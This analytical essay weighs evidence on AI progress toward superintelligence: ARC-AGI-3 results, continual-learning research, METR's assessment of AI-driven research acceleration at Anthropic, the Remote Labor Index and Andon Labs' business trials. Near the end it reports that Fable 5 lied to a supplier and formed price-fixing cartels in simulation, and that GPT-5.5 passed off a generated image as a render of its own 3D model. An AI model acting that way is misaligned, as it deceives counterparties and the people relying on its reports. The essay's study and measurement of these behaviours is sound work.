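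Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. He argues that researchers who had never seen a real election couldn't tell whether a simulated one was teaching their model to win votes. He also argues, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some of the information, such as what customers will pay for a product nobody has offered, doesn't exist until somebody acts. He makes a similar objection to continual learning, which is that automated researchers would need a wide range of real problems to find out which method was best.

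He therefore expects superintelligence to come from putting AI to work throughout the economy, which takes time. An AI company could build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras, but he thinks this would also be slow and very expensive.

Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and it is more convincing for some fields than others. A drone obeys known physics, so a simulator is useful for practicing flight, but not for learning to anticipate how an enemy will respond. Real-world data may also be easier to get than he suggests. One reader of the essay commented that industries where AI is easy to introduce might supply enough data for it to develop more general skills.

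### The reply: transfer and automated training

The strongest reply is that practice matters, but each new field may not require much of it. Nobody can practise being president thousands of times, so new presidents rely on general skills, such as planning and judging people, and learn the rest in office. If an AI's general skills transferred as well as theirs, it might need a few hundred real cases in a new field instead of millions.

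Automated researchers could also build the exercises. If 10,000 agents could each do the Mechanize engineer's week of work in a day, they would produce 3.65 million exercises a year, compared with about 50,000 from 1,000 engineers. But someone would still have to notice the failure each exercise should fix and make sure its score rewarded the right thing. Agents could plausibly do both in fields with reliable checks. Elsewhere, they might produce millions of exercises without knowing which were good. This half of the reply therefore depends on the half about transfer.

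### ARC-AGI-3: games that nobody has practised

The games in ARC-AGI-3 provide unusually direct evidence on transfer because their designers tried to make earlier practice useless. The games come without instructions and use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player has up to five keys, an undo button and a click. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the designers deliberately made the private ones harder than the public ones and different from them.

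Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its report that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each one. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The score for a level depends on how many moves it took. If the AI completes it in *a* moves and the human baseline is *h*, the score is

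(*h* / *a*)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. The baseline is roughly the middle result among people who completed the level. An AI that needs twice as many moves gets 25%, and ARC Prize ends the attempt at five times the typical human number. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

This scoring makes progress look abrupt. Suppose a model plays as efficiently as the baseline but has a 5% chance of solving each level it reaches. It will score about 0.4% on a five-level game. With a 60% chance per level it will score 19%, and with a 90% chance it will score 69%.

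At launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and those from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. The next models also stayed below 1%: GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, about double the score of GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff used coding agents to compare 160 replays with written strategies, then checked the findings by hand. They identified three common failures:

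- **Seeing an effect but missing the rule.** In one game, Opus learned that one key rotated a container and another poured paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container first and then pour to copy the target pattern.
- **Mistaking the game for a familiar one.** GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks.
- **Winning a level without understanding it.** Opus finished one first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking on the targets.

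Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but failed to settle on it.

By the end of the year, the scores were very different. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest ones, including 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard harness.

| Model | When reported | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
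| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% (public games: 13.3%) | Public games only: 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

### What the rise shows

Some of the early failure came from the harness, as did the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores. OpenAI found in July that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. But scores within the standard harness rose from below 1% to 81% in nine months, so most of that rise must have come from the models. ARC Prize noticed in September that GPT-6 Astra wrote compact notes on objects, positions and rules, which the spring models had failed to do.

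This is a reason to be cautious about claims that models lack an ability. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* partly attributed the gap between people and AI to "limitations in exploration strategies, hypothesis revision, and efficient planning under uncertainty". That was a reasonable description of the models at the time, but within five months a new model had largely closed the gap. A score near zero showed that models couldn't yet play the games under those conditions, but it was almost useless for predicting how long that would last.

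The rise also casts doubt on the test. ARC Prize believes that companies had trained models, deliberately or not, on puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 used the right colour codes for those puzzles although the prompt never mentioned them. A company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successes, millions of times. It could do the same with games. Outsiders can't see whether anyone did this for ARC-AGI-3, though the differences between the public and private games make such training harder.

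A high score doesn't require a broadly capable system. Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline. According to ARC Prize, the team's entry for an earlier prize in June was a small open model that treated each game as a coding problem, writing and running Python to solve it. This is a kind of transfer, since a coding agent can use the same approach wherever it can express the rules as a program and test them quickly.

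Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model's result impressive but asked how robust the ability was, and suspected that it would work best where answers can be verified. The games can't settle this, because completing a level is an exact and immediate check. They are good evidence that agents can now learn unfamiliar rules from quick feedback, which makes it hard to argue that AI can do only what it has practised. But they do little to answer Reed's argument about slow and vague feedback.

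The learning is also expensive. GPT-6 Astra's best run in the standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it.

### Learning that lasts

Continual learning would let a model keep what it learned in one of these games after the session ended. The obvious method is to train the model further on its new experience. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) explains that this often causes "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning new tasks makes a model worse at old ones.

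Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, propose a remedy modelled on human sleep. The paper, mostly by researchers at Google, dates from June. The model has several layers of memory, some of which change often and some rarely. While "awake", it takes in new material. "Sleep" then has two stages:

1. **Consolidation.** Before a fast-changing layer overwrites what it holds, the system adds a small set of new parameters to a slower layer. It trains only these, so that the updated model gives the same answers as the model did before the update. The older parameters in the slower layer stay frozen, which protects what they already store.
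2. **Dreaming.** The model writes practice material for itself, trains copies on it, and learns to write more of whatever made a copy perform better.

The most relevant experiment used Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from the model's initial training. An ordinary model translated much worse when its context contained material on both languages, one after the other, than when it contained material on only one. The version with three rounds of consolidation did almost as well on both languages as it had on each separately.

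In another experiment, models read a passage and later answered questions without it. The best sleep model got 48.9% right, compared with 31.9% for a model that had never seen the passage. A sleep model without dreaming, the step in which a model writes its own practice material, got 35.7%, so most of the gain came from dreaming.

These results show that researchers can reduce forgetting, but they are still far from matching an employee's six months of experience. The experiments mostly used models with one to eight billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading agents have. The best one still failed on about half the questions about a passage it had studied. Dreaming also needs a measure of performance to decide which practice helped. This brings back Reed's difficulty, because in a field without a good measure, the model cannot tell useful dreams from useless ones.

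Agents may not need to change their parameters if notes work well enough. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won ARC Prize's paper award for a system that lets a model search its complete history with code. This could help an agent remember that the shop's refund page depends on the order of the calculations. It is less clear that it could replace skill, because being able to look up every chess game you have played doesn't by itself make you a better player.

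### A test on things newer than the model

A company could freeze a model and wait six months. An outside body would then choose 20 things that hadn't existed when training ended, such as a programming tool, a tax rule, a laboratory instrument and a market for a new product. Only half would have quick automatic checks. Professionals from neighbouring fields would start learning them on the same day as the agents, with the same documents. The agents would also have to save what they learned and use it again weeks later, while still passing tests of their old skills.

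To test Reed's argument, the organisers would give some copies of the agent the same real cases as the professionals, with the same wait for results. Other copies would get no real cases, but could build as many simulations and exercises as their computing budget allowed. A third set would get no practice, to show what the model could already do. Specialists would then judge everyone's work on new cases without knowing who had done it.

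Reed would be right about that field if the copies that built their own exercises did much better on those exercises but no better on the new cases than the copies without practice. If they did as well on the new cases as the copies that learned from real ones, automated researchers could prepare a model for the field without first putting it to work there.

The organisers should report the ten fields without automatic checks separately. An agent that beat the professionals in all ten checkable fields and in half of the others would win 15 out of 20 but leave the disputed point open. Nine wins out of ten in the fields without checks would be much better evidence, because an agent that learned only as well as the professionals would do that well about 1% of the time. Beating people who are new to a field is still far from superintelligence, so the comparison should continue until those people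 have become experts.

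## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

An AI company would get new training exercises, or a working form of continual learning, sooner if AI were already speeding up its research. Published figures for the speed-up range from no significant effect at Google DeepMind to about twelvefold in the opinion of Anthropic's staff. The range is wide partly because people quote four different quantities: the share of code that AI writes, the time AI saves on a task, the speed of research, and the speed at which models become more capable.

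### From code to capability

AI's share of new code is the easiest measure to count and the least informative. At Google, that share was 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025, and has since reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Developers still review that code. If AI writes a change in a minute and an engineer spends two hours checking it, AI has written all the code but may have saved the engineer little time.

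Measuring how much time AI saves on a task requires an experiment, and such experiments have become hard to run. METR found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. It began a larger trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider its results unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost the people AI helped most, which would make the measured benefit too small. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long they had spent on any one task.

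When AI speeds up only some of the tasks in a project, the whole project speeds up by less, as Amdahl's law describes. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI does 80 hours of that work ten times faster. That work now takes 8 hours and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 hours and is about 3.6 times faster overall. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so the project could be at most five times faster.

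Experiments also need chips, which AI doesn't supply by working faster. Ryan Greenblatt proposed a formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and other forecasters have adopted it:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing for experiments^0.45

If researchers work 3.6 times faster with the same chips, software progress speeds up by a factor of 3.6^0.55, or about 2.0. At the limit, where researchers work five times faster, the factor would be 2.4.

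Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues used yearly growth factors of 3 for better algorithms and 3.75 for more computing power, so software accounts for about 45% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. With these factors, doubling the speed of software progress makes capability progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

| What gets faster | Speed-up factor |
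|---|---|
| 80% of a researcher's work | 10 |
| All of a researcher's work | 3.6 |
| Software progress, with the same chips for experiments | 2.0 |
| Capability progress, with training computing growing as before | 1.5 |

The exponents are rough guesses, but the order of the rows doesn't depend on them. An engineer who reports a tenfold speed-up and an evaluator who finds a 1.5-fold one could both be right about the same company.

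### What eight times as much code is worth

The most quoted figure of this kind comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) warned in July that code output is difficult to translate into research productivity. Earlier that month, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, had attempted it by assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that a line of code is worth what it was before, and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, the eightfold increase in code then raises a researcher's output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

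The eightfold rise in code output also gives reason to doubt the fixed limit in the 100-hour example. If research needed code and other work in strict proportion, code output could at most have doubled, because a researcher freed from all coding could do only twice as much of the other work. So either extra code can partly replace other work, as when a researcher runs a quick experiment instead of thinking for a day, or much of the extra code is worth very little.

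Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable work. METR staff also generate a lot of code they would never have written by hand, such as a web page that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Correcting for wordiness alone could lower the estimate to around 2. Kwa's estimate for coding agents is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the modelling. By the calculations above, a factor of 2.5 would make software progress about 1.7 times as fast and capability progress about 1.3 times as fast.

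Staff estimates are higher. In an Anthropic staff survey in March, the median estimate was that AI had raised output fourfold. But people are poor judges of this. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down by 20%, yet they believed it had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

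### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on capability progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

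METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only statistical error. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

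METR judged from all its evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the first acceleration, in late 2025. It found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

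Outsiders can check the index but not much else. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said the information could speed up other developers. METR disclosed that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

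Mowshowitz notes that a chart of Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Adding the unreleased internal models makes that reading hard to defend, so the evidence for a lasting acceleration comes largely from systems that nobody outside the company can test.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI plausibly caused the increase. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what the company wrote for the public in August with what it wrote for METR. In the public version, Anthropic described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97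 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

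None of these measurements could distinguish 1.97 from 2. The precise figure mattered because the policy attached consequences to it.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the pace of capability progress to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. If capability progress has doubled while training computing has grown as before, software must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the measured speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. She treats labour and experiment computing as equally important and therefore squares that factor, which means researchers must be working 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the figure needed today to roughly 10. Cotra did not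 contribute to her METR colleagues' assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. It differs from giving every researcher nine assistants, who would get in one another's way. She notes that the speedup is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, although self-reports proved misleading in METR's first trial.

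The large gap between Cotra's 10 and Kwa's 2.5 needs explaining. In the spring, Kwa estimated the effect of coding agents alone, and expected the true figure to be higher if AI also helped with other work. By October, AI might have been helping with much more than code, which could explain the gap. If it wasn't, then either something besides AI's work on research explains a good part of what METR measured, or the index overstated the change.

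Cotra argues that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But by her own reasoning, AI's help has to keep growing just to sustain the faster rate of progress, because the human workforce grows no faster than before. So even if METR's measurement is correct, a company could double its research speed and then stay at that speed or slow down again.

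### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

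The two code figures are compatible. If an engineer writes a one-sentence correction and AI writes 500 lines of code, the change counts towards both AI's share of the code and the 88% of changes that needed human help. If such corrections took as long as writing the code by hand, the 12% of changes that needed no help would make coding only 1.14 times faster (1 / 0.88). Corrections surely take less time than that, but the published figures don't show how much less. The company's account has also become less clear since October. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

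OpenAI has published far more detail about activity. In September it reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at customer prices. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI's supply of computing had also grown a lot. Fewer researchers were asking other teams for technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as these measures, because the work AI does worst takes up a growing share of researchers' effort.

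An agent-workday measures input rather than output. An agent that spends eight hours pursuing a wrong approach counts the same as one that finds a serious bug in ten minutes and then monitors a training run until evening.

On 18 November OpenAI added a report that separates inputs (such as agent use and researchers' time), the research process, and outputs (lines of code changed, experiments, and the company's own version of the capabilities index). In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong reads the charts as evidence against METR's conclusion. Agent use had grown about tenfold since July and code per contributor about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. The commenter argues that OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's, so a doubling caused by AI at one company should be visible at the other.

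This is a fair challenge, but the number of experiments doesn't measure progress either. A shortage of chips could keep that number flat while agents made each experiment better designed or less likely to fail because of a bug. The extra code could also be the barely useful kind that Kwa describes. Udinmwen quotes OpenAI as concluding that "humans are still central to AI development", and the company's agents still failed at more than half of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

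### A trial that nobody has to do without AI

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) was designed to avoid the problem that spoiled its earlier trial. METR gave every participant eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. It randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

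The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 had already made people 1.5 times faster at this task, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times faster. The method is useful because a company could repeat it with each new model and multiply the results, as long as the tasks stayed comparable.

The figure of 1.8 probably overstates the difference for research as a whole. The task has an exact and immediate measure of success, which suits agents. As with TasteVal's compute multipliers, a small advantage in quality can also save many hours. The measurement includes only people's active time, while a company also has to wait for experiments to finish. METR published the result as an unpolished note on a single task. It is good evidence that the newer model helps people more, but weak evidence for any particular number.

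### Why the companies' results differ

Much of the disagreement could come from the indices. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each use their own, with different tests, and neither index has a natural unit. Epoch AI's public index has kept rising at 14 points a year, so it shows no speed-up in the past year.

The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR's baseline period began in March 2024, six months before the first reasoning models. If the leading score had risen by 6 points a year until September 2024 and 14 points a year since, the average over that period would be about 11.5 points a year. Continued growth at 14 points a year would then look like a 1.2-fold acceleration. This can't explain the 1.9 figure, but it could explain a good part of the 1.4 that METR found across all developers, and METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the ways it might be wrong.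 Epoch AI also cautions that progress on tasks that are hard to check may not have sped up as much in 2024 as progress in mathematics and programming.

Google DeepMind's report of "no significant speed-up" doesn't mean there was none. On a scale like Epoch's, progress 1.3 times as fast would add about 4 extra points in a year, and Epoch's score for a single leading model is uncertain by around 3 points either way, so Google DeepMind could easily miss a speed-up of that size. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor at Anthropic were also 1.3, so the two companies might differ much less than their headlines suggest.

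More computing could account for some of the remaining difference. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but companies also use chips for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers who work four times as fast would speed up software progress 2.1 times with the same chips and 2.9 times with twice as many. Tadepalli infers the extra chips from the incentive, so Anthropic's figures could prove him wrong. If he is right, faster progress depends on a supply of chips that can't keep pace with software indefinitely.

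The differences between the companies may also be real. Anthropic could be using stronger models internally or organising its research better around agents, and OpenAI lost weeks of training to security problems in the summer. Google's engineers use its own Gemini models, though The Decoder relays a report that some at DeepMind may use Anthropic's Claude Code.

Finally, the public sees only part of the evidence, because each company decides which measures to publish. Only Anthropic has had this kind of assessment, and the company then removed the most informative material from it. METR's judgement deserves more weight than a company's statement about itself, but it can't show whether Anthropic is typical.

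### Measuring progress per unit of computing

The companies could largely settle this by measuring how much computing they need to reach a fixed level of performance. An outside body would write the tests and keep them secret. Every three months, each company would use its latest methods to train a model from scratch until it reached the required score, and the outside body would verify how much computing that took. Doing this at two model sizes would show whether an improvement still holds when models get larger. The total should include any computing spent on larger models that write training data, since otherwise a company could understate the computing a small model needs by training it on a big model's output.

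Better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. If software progress were twice as fast, the cut would be ninefold, and a year's results would clearly show the difference even with a 30% error in each measurement. Progress 1.2 times as fast would produce a 3.7-fold cut, which a year's results couldn't distinguish from a threefold one, so a small acceleration would take several years to confirm.

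The companies should register the tests, the formula and the size of change that would count as acceleration before anyone sees a result. They should also rerun their methods from 2024 and 2025 on the same tests, which would replace the disputed baseline with a measured one. To find out how much of any acceleration comes from AI, they could randomly assign half their research teams the newest model and the other half one from six months earlier. Both halves would get the same number of chips, and the companies would compare how much computing each half's discoveries save.

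If Anthropic's requirement fell ninefold in a year and Google DeepMind's threefold, the difference between the companies would be real. If both fell threefold, METR's doubling would have come from the index or the choice of baseline. Outsiders would need only the scores, the computing used for training and experiments, and the number of staff. The methods could stay secret, which would remove much of Anthropic's stated reason for redacting the evidence.

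## Does the ability show up in paid work?

An AI company can put a new agent to work as soon as it is useful. Other employers have been much slower, and people disagree about why. Critics argue that agents anywhere near superintelligence would already be doing most remote computer work. Supporters of the short route reply that use lags behind ability, and that a company could automate its own research while most other offices changed little.

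The supporters are probably right about the order. An AI company understands its agents, keeps most of its work in files they can read, and can reorganise a research team without anyone's permission. A hospital must deal with privacy law, old software and professional rules. But adoption can also be slow because the agents lack an ability the work requires. A good freelancer can start right away with a written brief and a folder of files, and will ask if something is unclear. If a firm has to rewrite its procedures before an agent can help, the agent lacks an ability that the freelancer has.

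To separate the two explanations, someone has to compare agents' finished work with what a paid professional produced from the same brief, and then look at how much of that work clients give to AI. If agents' floor plans passed 80% of the time at a tenth of the price, and architects still used them for only one job in twenty, adoption would be the problem. If the floor plans failed, that would be enough to explain why architects rarely used them.

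### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, judged finished work across a wide range of freelance projects. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding some projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's result. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone swapped for a marquise cut. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost over $10,000.

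An agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three people compare the two results and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Many failures were crude, such as corrupted files or an 8-second video for a client who asked for 8 minutes. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

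| Agent | Reported | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Some of the early rise came from better working conditions. The original tests had a limit of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. In the July tests, described in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each result as a demanding client would, because agents tended to rate their own work too highly. The 23-point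 jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is too large to be luck, because with about 240 projects, chance alone would typically move a score near 40% by no more than six points either way.

People still judge the projects because an AI judge proved too lenient. The Center for AI Safety built one, tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models, and tried it on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and presented an attractive picture from an image generator as a render of it. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, and agents are still weak at operating such software. The leniency of AI judges is also a reason to discount some results from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of well-specified tasks from 44 professions. Wiblin reports that graders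 preferred a human's answer to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, but those graders were AI models.

Mazeika and colleagues report that human judges agreed 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time. Agreement will be much more informative now that the best agent passes four projects in ten.

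The July results also make time horizons harder to apply outside software, because agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The agents couldn't transcribe a short piece of music, which a musician can do fairly quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. An employer therefore can't use a long time horizon on coding tasks to work out which other remote jobs an agent can do.

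### What a project-level success rate leaves out

The index omits much of what makes a job hard to hand over. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results, such as improving a website's search ranking. The final projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The freelancer who had done each job also supplied its brief, and reviewers filled any gaps they found. Real clients often leave out something important and don't realise it until they see the first draft.

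A success rate doesn't show whether AI saves money, either. Suppose a client has an agent try every project first, at $150 an attempt, and hires a freelancer if the result is no good. At a success rate of 41.3%, this saves money only on projects that would otherwise cost more than about $363 (150 / 0.413), and at least half the projects in the index cost less than that. The threshold falls if attempts get cheaper and rises if you count the time spent checking. The judges had the professional's version beside them when they checked, but a client would have to work out which four projects in ten were good without one.

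The rate also weights cheap and expensive projects equally. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but would have earned only 1.2% of the money, $1,720 out of $143,991.

Human level on this index is probably somewhat below 100%, because a second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes fall short of the first. Even a perfect score would show only that AI matched experienced freelancers on this kind of project, which is far from superintelligence in the strong sense.

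The index removes most of the obstacles to adoption, because no client has to trust the agent, change software or sign a contract. The best agent still falls short on most projects, so slow adoption can't be the whole reason that people still do this work. The result matters less for the research route, because the index includes a lot of design, video and 3D work that an automated AI researcher wouldn't need to do.

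### Whether the code is fit to merge

Coding matters more for that route. An agent's change to a program counts as finished work if the people who maintain the program would merge it, meaning accept it into the code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark built to test this. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each.

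The instructions deliberately leave some requirements unstated. Suppose the shop's discount-code bug affects refunds as well as purchases. A thorough agent should fix both, even if the person reporting the bug mentions only purchases. It should also follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code where it can, and write tests that would catch the bug if it came back.

Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%, and Fable 5.2 has since scored 49.1%. These figures are averages across solutions. Each solution gets a weighted mark on many criteria, or zero if it fails one that would block merging, so the averages don't measure the share of changes that maintainers would merge. An agent could average 45% by meeting all the blocking criteria on half the tasks and earning 90% of the marks on those, or by meeting them on 60% of the tasks and earning 75%.

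Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in which weaknesses the benchmark exposes. The benchmark may also set a higher standard than human contributors meet. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and Cognition's reviewers often found subtle flaws in the accepted versions. Some merged code might therefore score badly. Testing human contributors on the same criteria would show how much of the gap is specific to AI.

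A benchmark from the data company Snorkel AI also showed a large difference between code that works and code that is well designed. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of tasks when the code only had to work, but 15.9% when design quality also counted. Fable 5 went from 46.5% to 29.1%, so the two models' ranking reversed. A company that chose GPT-5.5 because its code worked more often would have picked the worse agent for code that other people have to maintain.

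### Shops, cafés and vending machines

Running a business combines many tasks over months, and its bank balance is a measure of success that is hard to dispute. The startup Andon Labs has tested AI at this in simulation and in real premises.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes an Andon Labs simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, dealing with hostile suppliers and delays. Wiblin reports that final balances rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in the year to July. Andon Labs thinks a good human player could make over $60,000. Models tend not to work out how to maximise profit over the whole game.

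Profit is also a flawed measure of skill. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competitor's lower price. In other simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. A more honest model could make less money and so appear less capable, even though the dishonest one could expose a real owner to legal action.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April, run by an agent called Mona that is built on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained permits for outdoor seating, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. An Andon Labs staff member blamed the model's limited context, the amount of text it can process at once. When an old order drops out of the context, Mona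 has no record of placing it.

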